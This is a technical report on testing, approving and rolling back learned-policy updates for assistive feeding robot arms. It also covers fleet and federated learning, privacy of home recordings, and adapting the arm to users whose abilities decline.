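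1. Replay and simulation have turned up no unexplained change in movement and no new danger.
2. If the update changed anything that the face skills use, the arm has made 3,000 varied approaches to the dummy at full speed without a face failure. After any failure, the technician rejects the update, and a corrected version starts again from zero.
3. If the face skills are unchanged, their earlier 3,000 trials still count. The arm has made 30 clean approaches to the dummy, each straight after using the new skill.
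4. The new skill has beaten the old version in a sequential test, works often enough to be useful to the user, and has broken no safety requirement in any trial.
5. Each of the other 17 skills that shares changed weights has succeeded in at least eight of ten trials. A skill that really works 90% of the time has a 7% chance of missing that mark, so about one of the 17 will probably miss it by bad luck. The technician compares any such skill with its old version before deciding.
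6. If the face skills changed, the user has eaten ten supervised meals without a face failure, the first five at half speed. Otherwise, the user has tried only the new skill under supervision. In both cases, the user can reject the update for any reason, including that it feels wrong.

The ten meals add only 300 approaches, too few to measure the failure rate, so their purpose is to find out what a dummy can't show. The results then go to whoever has to approve the update.

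This rule requires at least 25 hours of testing for a change to feeding, while a cupboard skill with its own adapter might take an afternoon to test. That is another reason to keep updates from changing the feeding weights.

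## Who approves an update, and how it is undone

After testing, someone has to decide whether to install the update on the arm. Five kinds of people could make that decision, and each misses something important.

| Who | What they can judge | What they can't see | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Comfort, timing, whether the new skill is worth having | Rare failures; contact they can't feel | Gains the independence and suffers any injury |
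| Family or paid caregiver | Posture, swallowing, how meals go on bad days | What the update changed; how an approach feels | Less work, quicker meals, no blame |
| Occupational therapist | Whether the movement suits this body | The weights; most meals, because visits are short | The client's progress; a professional reputation |
| Manufacturer | Code, training data, test results | This kitchen, and this user when tired | Sales, fewer service visits, less liability |
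| Outside assessor | Whether the tests support the manufacturer's claims | Daily life in the home | Little to gain from a good update, much to lose from a bad one |

The caregiver's interest matters a lot in practice. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), seven participants suggested that a caregiver's tolerance for a system strongly influences whether people adopt, keep or abandon it. A caregiver who needs lunch over in 15 minutes might sincerely approve a faster approach.

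A caregiver's opinion of the robot may also differ from the user's. The review *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* reports that 73% of caregivers had positive interactions with a robot, compared with 43% of people with dementia. Only 20% of the people with dementia valued their caregiver's opinion of the robot.

### Consent and testing

The main argument for leaving the decision to the user is that the arm touches their body. If an update is refused, they may also spend another year being fed by somebody else. People who can use their hands take small risks with hot soup and sharp knives at every meal without needing a professional's permission. Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021) list threats to autonomy, as well as safety, among the risks of personalising robots for people with dementia.

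The main objection to relying on the user's consent is that it doesn't change how often the arm fails, and the user can't judge that rate from a trial lunch. The user may also feel unable to refuse, for instance if the manufacturer stops supporting the old version.

One argument for letting the user decide is that tests on a dummy can't show whether a risk is worth taking. An assessor might reject an arm that bumps the user's lip three times a year, leaving them with a hurried caregiver who does so every month. This is a good reason to compare the arm with how the user eats now rather than with a perfect arm.

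A sensible rule needs both tests to establish how large the risk is and the user's decision on whether to take it. The hard case is when a user wants an update that did not meet the safety limit. If the tests have measured the risk and it falls only on the user, their wish should count for a great deal, although the manufacturer may still refuse to supply the update. If nobody has measured the risk, the user can't give informed consent to it.

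Approving an update should also take more effort than undoing one. Suppose the user answers with a switch that registers the intended answer 90% of the time. If the robot requires a "yes" on two different days, it will wrongly record approval for only 1% of the updates the user doesn't want. An update the user wants will be approved in the first round 81% of the time, and otherwise the user only has to wait for another round of questions. One signal should be enough to undo an update, because a mistaken press usually just returns the user to last week's version.

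### Matching the approval to the change

| Change | Who or what checks it | Who approves it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting, within combinations tested for this user | Software | User | One command |
| A new memory, such as a mug or a habit | The robot reads the entry back | User | Delete the entry |
| New weights for a skill away from the face | Technician, in the home | Manufacturer, then user | Restore the previous version |
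| A new or changed skill near the face | Technician with a dummy head; therapist at supervised meals; outside assessor if the manufacturer hadn't planned the change | Manufacturer and therapist, then user | Restore the previous version or switch the skill off |

Allergies and swallowing restrictions need a different rule from other memories. Anybody in the home should be able to record one immediately, but deleting one should require approval from both the user and a clinician.

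The caregiver can stop the arm at any time and should have a say in any extra work that an update creates, but shouldn't approve an update on behalf of a user who can decide. The manufacturer may have to switch off a dangerous skill without waiting for the user's consent, but that doesn't entitle it to install a replacement. It also has to warn the household, since somebody must then provide the next meal.

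Small changes to the arm's behaviour shouldn't need a formal review. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, note that having a person validate what a robot learns can protect autonomy and reduce bias. But it slows the robot down, people's feedback can be contradictory, and it is unclear whether they stay engaged over time. A user who has to approve 20 trivial changes a week will probably start saying yes to everything.

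The form of the approval request matters too. The ten caregivers interviewed for *Remindful* (2026), a reminder system for people with dementia, wanted less monitoring, continued control, and summaries instead of raw data. For a feeding update, a summary might read: "The fork will come in from the left. It made 3,000 practice approaches without a bad contact. Hold your switch for three seconds to go back."

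### What caregivers approve in dementia care

*An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that talks with people with dementia about their own photographs. Before a session, the caregiver or the participant uploads pictures, stories and answers about the participant's habits and preferences to a website. A language model uses this material to hold the conversation, and a separate layer checks each reply before the robot speaks. Caregivers can edit the material later, but they don't approve new model weights.

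The analysis covers 11 people with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia and one healthy older adult, who each had one session of 5 to 30 minutes at a care facility or senior center. Caregivers rated the interface 4.6 out of 5, though some wanted more flexible control. One participant was agitated before the session began. A stored profile can't predict that, so somebody who knows the person still has to judge whether they are up to a session that day.

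This practice corresponds to the "new memory" row of the table. It supports letting caregivers contribute facts, but is weak evidence about how to approve a feeding update, because the robot gave no physical help. *MEMOR-E* (2026), a robot for people with Alzheimer's disease, is limited to reversible, non-invasive actions through a tablet and doesn't handle objects or medicines. A fork hitting a tooth can't be undone the way a wrong photograph can be dismissed. People with dementia may also need help with decisions that the user in the invented case can make alone.

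### Planned and unplanned changes in law

US and EU law both treat changes that the manufacturer planned before sale differently from those it didn't.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise later changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's current, non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their risks. A change that is outside the plan or can't meet its criteria needs a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The guidance covers only devices that the FDA reviews before sale through one of three routes, so an arm sold without such a review can't have an authorised plan.

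The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance allows changes that differ between patients if the plan explains which local conditions justify them. It also recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as the last version, which helps catch small changes that add up. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether users can opt out of an update and whether there is a plan to reverse it, but it requires neither. A plan for changes might cover an adapter for a sticking door but might not cover a first toothbrushing skill, because planned changes must stay within the device's intended use.

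Under the EU's AI Act, a change after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If a high-risk system keeps learning, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. Under the Machinery Regulation, an unplanned change is substantial if it creates a hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs further protection. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, so before retraining an arm outside the manufacturer's plan, an installer should check whether this applies. Safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning need assessment by an outside body.

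The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 moves the high-risk AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation. An arm sold as a medical device would probably stay under the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI built into regulated products have been postponed to 2 August 2028.

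### Rollback as a procedure

Rollback means returning the robot to an earlier, tested version of its policy and settings, and its memory has to go back with them. For example, an update might change the image encoder that turns photos of the user's mug into lists of numbers. If a technician restores the old encoder but keeps the lists made by the new one, they won't match, and the arm may choose the wrong mug. A setting such as "medium speed" may also mean something different in each version.

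1. Before the update, the technician saves the weights, adapters, movement scale, settings, memory, camera calibration and software as one package. The package includes a record of the camera position, chair tilt and spoon used in the tests.
2. The package stays on the arm's own computer, so going back doesn't require an internet connection.
3. The user and the technician agree in advance what will trigger a rollback.
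4. When a trigger occurs, the arm stops and moves away from the user's face. Only then does the software load the old package.
5. The software compares the present conditions with the saved record. If they differ, skills near the face stay off until somebody has checked them.
6. The technician keeps the rejected version and its logs, to find out what went wrong.

When someone undoes an update, allergies, swallowing restrictions and any safety limit that somebody has tightened since the last version must stay in force. Otherwise, undoing a cupboard update from Tuesday could delete the record of a milk allergy that a caregiver entered on Wednesday.

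A single face failure or a request from the user, for any reason, should trigger a rollback. Less serious faults need a threshold. Suppose the old version drops 2% of bites, or about two a day. If the threshold is six dropped bites in one day, an equally good update would reach it by chance on about 1% of days. An update that drops 8% of bites would reach it on the first day about three times in four. The software should count these faults itself, since a tired user may not report them. It could also count how often the caregiver takes over, which the MEMOR-E researchers plan to measure in future studies.

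The user needs one reliable input to start the fallback, such as a shoulder switch they can press during a bite. A short press could stop the arm and move it clear, and a three-second press could restore the previous version. Neither action should depend on the learned policy, speech recognition or a menu. If the previous version can't run either, the long press should also call a caregiver, because the user will still need help eating. The technician should test both presses with the user's own switch after every update.

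### When the old weights no longer fit

Matching checksums show that the old weights are back, but the arm's movements also depend on the camera images. If somebody has bent the camera bracket since that version was last used, or a new cushion has raised the user's head by 3 cm, the restored policy will make different movements or make the same ones in the wrong place.

The user may also have changed their habits to suit the update. Suppose the old version brought the fork all the way to the lips, while the new one stopped 4 cm short and the user learned to lean forward. After a rollback, they may lean into a fork that is still moving.

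After any such change, the technician should repeat the dummy tests before the old version feeds anyone. Until then, a caregiver feeding the user is the safer fallback.

### Removing one habit without a full rollback

Rollback can undo too much. If the third of six updates taught the arm to grab the red cup when the user asks for the blue one, restoring the version from before that update also removes the three later improvements.

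Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, try to remove only the unwanted habit. They divide the examples into those the policy should forget, those it should retain, and similar cases that must keep working. They then train adapters in three stages: first in the image encoder, then in the part that links images to language, and finally in the layers that produce actions. In simplified form, training minimises

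error on retained behaviour + change in how the policy processes other images − error on the habit − distance from the old response to the habit

with a weight on each term. The minus signs mean that training makes the policy worse at the habit and moves it away from its old response.

On benchmark tasks based on recorded robot data, OpenVLA succeeded 78% of the time after this treatment and showed unsafe or forbidden behaviour in 5% of tests. A simpler method that only increased the error on the habit had the same violation rate, but succeeded 40% of the time. Treating the image encoder alone left violations at 12%, which suggests that such habits span several parts of the network.

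However, the method lowered accuracy on the actions the policy was supposed to keep by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The habit partly returned, with violations rising from 5% to 8%, when the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each, as an engineer might do to fit a policy on a small computer. A technician should therefore test the compressed version that will run on the arm.

Ranjan and Polyzou do not guarantee that their method removes the habit, and they did not test it on a physical robot. They warn that repeated removals could gradually make the policy worse, and that somebody could use the method to remove a safety constraint. Using it therefore needs the same approval as any other change to the weights.

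For a home arm, there are usually cleaner ways to remove a habit than VLA-Forget. If the habit came with a separate adapter, the technician can switch that adapter off. If it is in shared weights and the recordings still exist, the technician can go back to the second version and retrain it on the later recordings without the bad ones. VLA-Forget is more useful when the recordings are gone or retraining would take too long, and for skills used away from the face.

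## Pooling experience from many homes

A robot in one home gathers experience slowly. The 1,200 attempts that would take 200 days at one cupboard door would take two days across a hundred homes with similar doors. This speed is the main attraction of a fleet, in which many deployed robots pool their experience to train a shared policy. The cycle of pooling and training has four steps.

1. Each robot records its attempts: the camera images, its movements, the outcome and any corrections from a person.
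2. It sends the recordings to a server.
3. The server trains the shared policy on recordings from all the robots, usually mixed with older data.
4. The server sends the new version to every robot.

In research fleets, the new version can reach the robots within a minute. For an assistive arm, the tests and approvals belong between steps 3 and 4.

### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this cycle on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks. Four involved stocking grocery shelves, coolers and freezers. The four longer tasks were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes in a box.

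Training began with 652.5 hours of recordings. About 337 hours were demonstrations, and 128 hours were attempts by earlier policies, both good and bad. In the other 188 hours, people deliberately explored ways the task could fail. The fleet then practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. Operators took over when an attempt needed correcting.

| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
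|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| Demonstrations, then imitation of fleet attempts and corrections | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| New method, before the fleet practised | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| New method, after the fleet practised | 99% | 91% | 95% |

For the long tasks, the 95% figure uses the average score across individual steps, and a step that needed a second try still earned half a point. A score of 91% on these tasks therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten drinks were made correctly. The table also shows that 12 of the 19 percentage points gained came from better use of old recordings, before the fleet had practised.

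Imitating human corrections lowered the score for tea from 64% to 60%. Wang and colleagues suspect that people corrected the robots in inconsistent ways.

### Judging recordings of mixed quality

A fleet's recordings contain expert runs, clumsy runs and failures, so the policy shouldn't copy all of them. The new method uses a critic to estimate how likely each movement is to lead to success. That estimate depends on how promising the resulting situation is, which in turn depends on what the robot does next.

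Suppose a lid is half on a box, and the recordings contain ten ways of continuing from there. The critic rates six of them 0.2 and four of them 0.9. The average is 0.48, which makes the situation look poor only because some earlier attempts handled it badly. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the whole spread of ratings, and then take a value from the upper part of the spread. During fleet practice, the rule is roughly

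percentile = 90 − 30 × uncertainty

where uncertainty runs from 0, when the predicted ratings are all the same, to 1, when they are spread evenly over the whole scale. In the lid example it is about 0.13, so the system uses the 86th percentile, which is 0.9. If the ratings were more scattered, the percentile would move down towards the 60th, and the system would put less trust in a few high ratings. Training then shifts the policy towards movements that the critic rates highly.

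On the long tasks, the method scored 91% after fleet practice, compared with 78% for a version that predicted a single number. But it rewards the robot only for finishing the task, so a feeding arm trained this way would receive full reward for getting a bite to the mouth even if the fork had scraped the user's cheek. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety.

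### From four robots to 96

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested whether a fleet of robots can improve without more human demonstrations or corrections. The policies had already learned from both. After that, operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches of recording and trains on those more often. It never copies the failed movements. With 16 robots, success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% without it.

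The researchers repeated the phone-packing experiment with different fleet sizes and tested each policy 120 times on two robots that hadn't contributed data.

| Robots in the fleet | Success at packing a phone |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

The small fleets made the policy worse, perhaps because they had too few successful examples to match the various failures. Because each robot collected data for the same length of time, larger fleets also had more data, so the experiment can't show whether the number of robots or the amount of data mattered more.

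The gains shrink as success approaches 100%. Failures fell from six to two in 120 trials when the fleet grew from 64 to 96 robots, but that difference could easily be chance. The success rate for flower arranging stayed at 99.2% when the fleet grew from eight robots to 16.

The gains from training on human corrections levelled off much earlier. Success at assembling a stool was 80% with four robots and with eight, then fell to 63.3% with 16, possibly because the operators couldn't watch so many robots closely. With one robot, success fell from 63.3% before the corrections to 1.7% after them. The researchers suggest that the policy had overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. The same could happen to an arm retrained on a single caregiver's corrections.

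The 96 robots stood at a single site, where staff labelled and reset 9,834 attempts in one day. The robots in *Learning while Deploying* also had operators on hand. Neither study mentions a disabled participant or a private home, and no task involved touching a person. If an arm in each of 96 homes opened a cupboard six times a day, the fleet could match that number of attempts in about 17 days, but the households would have to do the labelling and resetting.

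### How a rising average hides harm

All 96 robots were the same model and shared a policy, though not always the same version at the same time. Even so, *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that two of them succeeded in most of their attempts while two others failed in most of theirs. Differences between homes will probably be larger.

Suppose an update goes to 1,000 users. For 995 of them, the success rate rises by 2 percentage points. The other five have an unusual body or input device, and their success rate falls by 20 points. The average change is

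(995 × 2 − 5 × 20) / 1,000 = +1.89 points

The manufacturer would see a clear improvement. A trial in 50 randomly chosen homes would probably not reveal the problem either, because it would have a 77% chance of including none of the five.

If a system copies only successful attempts, the users for whom the arm fails most often may contribute the fewest examples. The shared policy then learns mainly from people whose bodies already suit the arm.

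Reporting results by group helps if the groups are narrow enough. If the five users belong to a group of 100 people who steer with a chin stick, and the other 95 gain 2 points, the group's average still rises by 0.9 points. Checking each user as well is safer. Suppose the old version succeeds 80% of the time, and each home has 100 recorded attempts with each version. An alarm for any drop in success rate of 15 points or more would catch about four of the five users and raise about one false alarm among the other 995. The manufacturer should run this check on attempts away from the face, so that no user has to discover over 100 real meals that an update has made feeding worse.

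Another remedy is to give some users more weight when training or choosing an update. In the example, each of the five would have to count about 20 times as much as each of the other users before the average turned negative. Weighting their recordings that heavily would magnify any mistakes in them. Weighting also can't help if two users need opposite movements in situations that look the same on camera.

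A shared base with personal adapters deals with that conflict more directly. The base learns what most homes have in common, such as how to grip a cup, and each adapter learns what one user needs. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a related arrangement in simulation, in which eight sites fine-tuned one VLA together but each kept part of the policy personal. Compared with sharing the whole policy, this raised the success rate from 75.25% to 85.75% for SmolVLA, a small VLA with little pretraining. The rate hardly changed for π0.5 and fell from 91% to 86.25% for GR00T. The shared part scored 0% by itself in every test, so a new user would have had no working robot. An adapter added to a complete base avoids this problem because the base still works without it.

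The simplest remedy is to withhold the update from the five users. The average gain then rises to 1.99 points, and no user's results get worse. But the manufacturer has to keep supporting the old version for these five, and they miss any safety fixes in the new one unless somebody adds them separately. Withholding the update is a good temporary measure, but a poor permanent one because these users already get the least from the arm.

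### When the base changes beneath an adapter

A personal adapter corrects one particular version of the base. Suppose the base stops the fork 4 cm from the lips, and the adapter of a user who can't lean forward moves it the remaining 4 cm. The manufacturer then improves the base so that it stops 1 cm from the lips. The old adapter still adds 4 cm, so the robot now aims the fork 3 cm past the lips, which is dangerous even though the base and the adapter each work as intended.

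In a real network, the effect is harder to predict. One layer with an adapter calculates

output = (*W* + *BA*)*h*

where *h* is the input from earlier layers. A new base changes *W*, and it usually changes *h* too, so even the adapter's own contribution *BAh* is different. The software should therefore store each adapter with the checksum of its base, and refuse to load it on any other until somebody has chosen one of three options.

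| Option | What it needs | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Retest the old adapter on the new base | The full tests for every skill the adapter affects | The base has changed little, and the skill stays away from the face |
| Retrain the adapter, then test it | Stored recordings from the home, or the old policy as a teacher | The new base is clearly better at something the user needs |
| Pin the old base | Storage, and continued support from the manufacturer | The adapter affects feeding, and the user is happy with it |

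Pinning, or keeping the old base model, is usually best for skills near the face, because the earlier 3,000 approaches to the dummy still count as tests of that model. Storage is not a major obstacle, since Duan and colleagues give the size of π0.5 as 7.24 GB. An arm could keep the old base for feeding and a new one for cupboards, but it would need enough memory to load both at once, or time to switch between them before a meal.

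Frequent updates make all three options difficult. The fleet in *Learning while Deploying* received a new version every 50 training steps. If every user has a personal adapter, updating the base a few times a year is more realistic.

### What recordings of care reveal

When the arm feeds the user, its cameras have to film the user's face, often with the mouth open. They may also record a breathing tube, a half-dressed body, the labels on medicines, and caregivers or visitors who never agreed to be filmed. Times of use show when the user eats, sleeps and is alone. Joystick signals can show that a tremor is getting worse, perhaps before the user has told anyone. Blurring faces doesn't solve the problem, because the policy needs images of the mouth.

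The recordings are large. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a typical attempt of about two minutes took up 1.58 GB. If each of the 90 daily approaches in the invented case lasted 30 seconds, recordings in that format would come to about 37 GB a day. The 96 robots also sent their camera images to distant servers, which calculated each movement. An arm that worked this way would send images out of the home even if the user had refused to contribute to training.

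### Sharing weight updates instead of recordings

In federated training, the recordings stay in the home. A computer there trains a copy of the policy and sends only the changes in its weights to the server, which combines them:

new weights = old weights + Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × change from home *k*

Here *n*ₖ is the number of training examples in home *k*, and *n* is the total. The server sends the result back, and the next round begins.

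Duan and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on pooled recordings.

| Test | Pooled recordings | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation, eight sites | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| GR00T, simulation, eight sites | 96.75% | 91.0% |
| SmolVLA, simulation, eight sites | 90.0% | 75.25% |
| π0.5, real arms, two sites | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| π0.5, real arms, three sites | 67.8% | 43.3% |

The real arms are a better guide to homes than the simulation, in which all eight sites used the same robot and differed only in their tasks. The real sites also differed in camera position, lighting, operators' habits and arm calibration. At two of them, recordings of the same wrist joint were about 102° apart on average, even though the arms were the same model. The federated policy usually reached the right cube but couldn't grip or stack it precisely. A manufacturer could probably reduce the variation between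 sites by calibrating every arm the same way before delivery, but kitchens and caregivers would still differ.

Sending only an adapter makes federated training more practical. For π0.5, it cut the data that each home sends per round from 7.24 GB to 0.24 GB and reached the same success rate in simulation, though it needed more rounds. Every home would still need a computer powerful enough to train the adapter. Labels are another obstacle, since nobody at home types an instruction for each recording. *ForgeVLA* (2026) has the robot choose each missing instruction from a fixed list.

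If recordings stay at home, a break-in at the manufacturer's server can't expose them. But someone who studies a home's weight changes may still be able to infer something about the data behind them. *RoboFL* (2026), which describes another federated method, warns that updates may leak information this way and that the method offers no formal privacy guarantee. The recordings on the home computer also need protection from thieves, visitors and repair staff.

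Two techniques can strengthen the protection. With secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the changes from many homes. With differential privacy, the system limits the size of each home's contribution and adds random noise, so that the result hardly depends on whether any one home took part. The limit and the noise make it harder for the shared policy to learn from five unusual users. Reporting by group creates a similar conflict, since the manufacturer has to know who belongs to each group, and the members of a group of five are easy to identify.

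### What two companies say about home data

Makers of general household robots have published clearer statements about pooling experience than makers of assistive arms. 1X planned to deliver its humanoid NEO to its first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports that the company's technicians can control the robot remotely with the owner's permission, and that these sessions can help train its AI.

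The same article included a reader poll about a robot that learns from data in their home. Of the 870 readers who answered, 48 were happy with the idea and 340 called it awful and a breach of privacy. People who depend on a robot to eat might answer differently, but they would have less freedom to refuse.

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers information from its website and other dealings with customers, but doesn't describe the robot's recordings. It allows the company to sell or transfer personal information in a merger or bankruptcy. Anyone buying an assistive arm should ask for a written statement of what would happen to the arm's recordings in either case.

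Sunday, which makes a wheeled robot called Memo, collects training data from people who wear sensor gloves while doing chores in their own homes. In *Your privacy is protected*, Sunday promises that Memo doesn't need to learn through remote control in the customer's home. This is more private, but the statement doesn't rule out uploading recordings of the robot's own work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company planned to place robots with 50 households in late 2026. Gloves would work less well for feeding, because the movement has to suit the person being fed as well as the one holding the fork.

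Opting out of training usually stops only new recordings. A policy already trained on a user's data keeps what it learned, and removing it is difficult, as VLA-Forget's partial success showed. For intimate care, training on the user's recordings should therefore be off until the user turns it on, and refusing should not disadvantage them. The user should also be able to share recordings of the cupboard without sharing any recordings of their meals.

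### How one home's faulty corrections spread

The user in the earlier example has a shoulder that pulls every correction 3 cm to the right. If robots in many homes learn from pooled corrections, this error can change where the fork goes for every user, not just that one.

The size of the effect depends on how the server weights the homes. Suppose 99 homes each send one accurate correction a day, and the home with the faulty signal sends 40 because its user keeps trying to fix the error. That home supplies 40 of 139 corrections, or 29%. If the shared policy follows the average correction, the fork moves almost 0.9 cm to the right in all 100 homes. Giving every home equal weight reduces the shift to 0.03 cm, and using the median of the homes removes it.

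But the median would also ignore a user who really needs the fork 3 cm further to the right, for instance because they can't turn their head. The two users' corrections look identical to the server. Filtering out surprising data has the same weakness. When training on human corrections, *Learning from Fleet Experience* ignores the examples in each batch that the policy predicts worst, and warns that a poor prediction doesn't prove the person was wrong. Such a filter may discard the most useful corrections from a user with an unusual body.

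Where the fork should go depends on the user's body, so corrections to it belong in personal settings or a personal adapter, after the home system has checked the user's signals for bias. The fleet can pool what doesn't depend on the user's body, such as how to free a sticking door. Even for these tasks, skill varies a lot between people. When six operators did the phone-packing task by remote control, their success rates ranged from 25% to 95%.

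The server should also record which homes contributed to each version. If the manufacturer later traces a fault to one home's data, it can roll back every arm that received the affected version, remove that data and retrain. Without this record, it might have to discard months of good data from the other homes too.

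## Adapting to a user whose abilities change

An arm whose behaviour stays the same can stop suiting its user as the user's body changes. One person Jenamani and colleagues interviewed for FEAST could still make certain movements but expected that this might change, and suggested updating the robot "with the progression of the disease".

We found no study that tracks how a learned robot policy performs as its user's abilities decline. The closest evidence comes from clinical measurements, communication aids and short tests of robot controls.

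### How abilities change

Clinicians usually measure function in ALS on a scale from 48 (normal) down to 0. Boddy, Simpson and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating the minimum important difference in the ALSFRS-R-instrument* that people with motor neurone disease, mostly ALS, lost an average of 0.58 points a month. The true average loss is probably higher, because people whose disease progressed fast were less likely to complete later visits. The smallest difference that matters to patients is about 3.8 points over three months.

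Many people lose more than that while waiting for an arm. In *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, the German patients who received an arm waited 230 days on average. They had been losing 0.74 points a month, and at that rate they would have lost about 5.6 points during the wait. Another 53 patients never received an arm. Eleven of them died first, and for 16 the arm was unsuitable, in some cases because the disease had progressed. An installer should therefore measure the user's abilities again on delivery.

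Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that mainly affects boys, weakens the shoulders before the hands. Coratti, Pane and colleagues tested 219 patients on a 42-point scale of arm function (*Upper limb progression in Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, 2025). Scores fell by an average of 7.8 points in three years, and by 11.6 in patients who lost the ability to walk during that time. The table shows the averages for patients who had already lost the ability to walk at the start.

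| Part of the arm | Highest possible score | Score at the start | Loss in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder | 12 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Elbow | 17 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Wrist and fingers | 13 | 10.7 | 1.5 |

In the weakest group, the shoulder score was only 0.2, but the wrist and finger score was 9.1. Someone who can't lift a cup may therefore still be able to work a small joystick.

Multiple sclerosis is less predictable, and people can recover some of what they lose. According to *Outcome measures assisting treatment optimization in multiple sclerosis*, hand function may keep improving for up to 12 months after a relapse. Abilities also vary over a single day. *Determining minimal clinically important differences in ecological momentary assessment measures of fatigue* describes fatigue as the most variable of the common symptoms, both within and between days. *Fatigue and Its Association with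 Upper Limb Function* found only small to moderate links between greater fatigue and poorer arm function. It compared different people, so it doesn't show how much one person's control worsens by the evening.

The robot should handle daily changes in a user's abilities differently from long-term ones. Suppose a user can turn their head 40° at breakfast and 28° at dinner. A robot that stores the average, 34°, will hold the fork out of reach at dinner. A better design keeps separate morning and evening settings, and measures the long-term trend at the same time of day each week.

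### What has to change with the user

Most of the necessary changes are to settings and leave the policy's weights alone.

| What may need changing | Sign that it no longer fits | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Input device | Signals are slow or missing | Recalibrate it, use a different movement, or change the device |
| Limits on reach and head movement | The user strains to reach the fork, or can't | Measure the user's range again |
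| Bite transfer | The user can't lean forward to take the bite | Bring the food into the mouth |
| Speed | The user needs longer to swallow or to stop the arm | Slow the approach and lengthen the pauses |
| Level of autonomy | Steering takes more effort than the user wants to spend | Offer more automatic help |

Changing the method of bite transfer needs the most preparation. By default, FEAST measures the head's position once and stops the fork a set distance from the mouth. Its other method follows the head continuously and puts the food inside the mouth. Tests of the first method give little evidence about the safety of the second, so a technician should test the second on a dummy head while the user can still manage with the first.

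Limits on head position can also go out of date. FEAST goes into a safe state if it detects a head outside a zone based on the user's range of motion, which protects against mistaking a caregiver's face for the user's. But ALS can weaken the neck until the head drops forward, as *An Objective Functional Characterisation of Head Movement Impairment* describes. The user's head might then rest outside the zone, and the robot would not feed them. Moving the zone is safer than enlarging it, because a larger zone is more likely to include somebody else's face.

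The right speed depends partly on how fast the user can react. A fork moving at 10 cm a second travels 5 cm if the user takes half a second to press a switch, and 15 cm if they take a second and a half. With the slower reaction, the fork would have to slow to about 3.3 cm a second to keep the distance at 5 cm.

### Moving to another input

*Communication Support for People with ALS* reports that people with ALS use communication aids for an average of 25 to 31 months, depending on where in the body the disease began. It recommends devices that support several kinds of input, so that a user can move from, for example, hand control to head or eye tracking. The same advice makes sense for a robot arm.

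The closest long-term evidence comes from *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, which follows a woman with ALS who received a brain implant for communication while she could still use an eye tracker. At first she used the implant only outdoors, where the eye tracker worked poorly. About two and a half years after the operation, her eye control had deteriorated and she began using the implant more indoors. She later gave up the eye tracker. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* reports that she used the implant at home for around seven years. She never had to learn a new device after losing the old one, which is a good reason to introduce a user's next input early.

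Sometimes the user can keep the device and change what each movement does. *AMiCUS 2.0* (Rudigkeit and Gebhard, 2020) describes a system that controls a robot arm with three head movements: nodding, turning and tilting sideways. If the user can still make a movement but can't vary it smoothly, the system can treat it as a command at a single speed. A user who loses a movement completely has to switch between modes more. Controlling the gripper takes at least three modes with three head movements, but seven with only one. One person with advanced multiple sclerosis managed an everyday task with the system, but the study didn't follow that person as the disease progressed.

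Software can also look for movements that the user still has. Gulrez, Tognetti and colleagues (2011), in *Controlling Wheelchairs by Body Motions*, used a shirt with 52 sensors. The participant moved his arms and shoulders freely for ten seconds, and the software found the combination of signals at each joint that varied most. He then chose to control the speed of a virtual reality wheelchair with his elbows and steer it with his shoulders. Gulrez and colleagues argue that the mapping from movements to commands "cannot be static", because users may improve with practice or lose movement. However, the signal that varies most isn't always the one the user controls best, since a tremor can also make a signal vary a lot.

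Gesture detectors need similar updates. In a FEAST test, three able-bodied people imitated users with limited movement. Detectors fitted to each person's movements scored 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.63 for detectors that weren't. So recording a few new examples may be enough to keep a gesture usable as the user's movement weakens.

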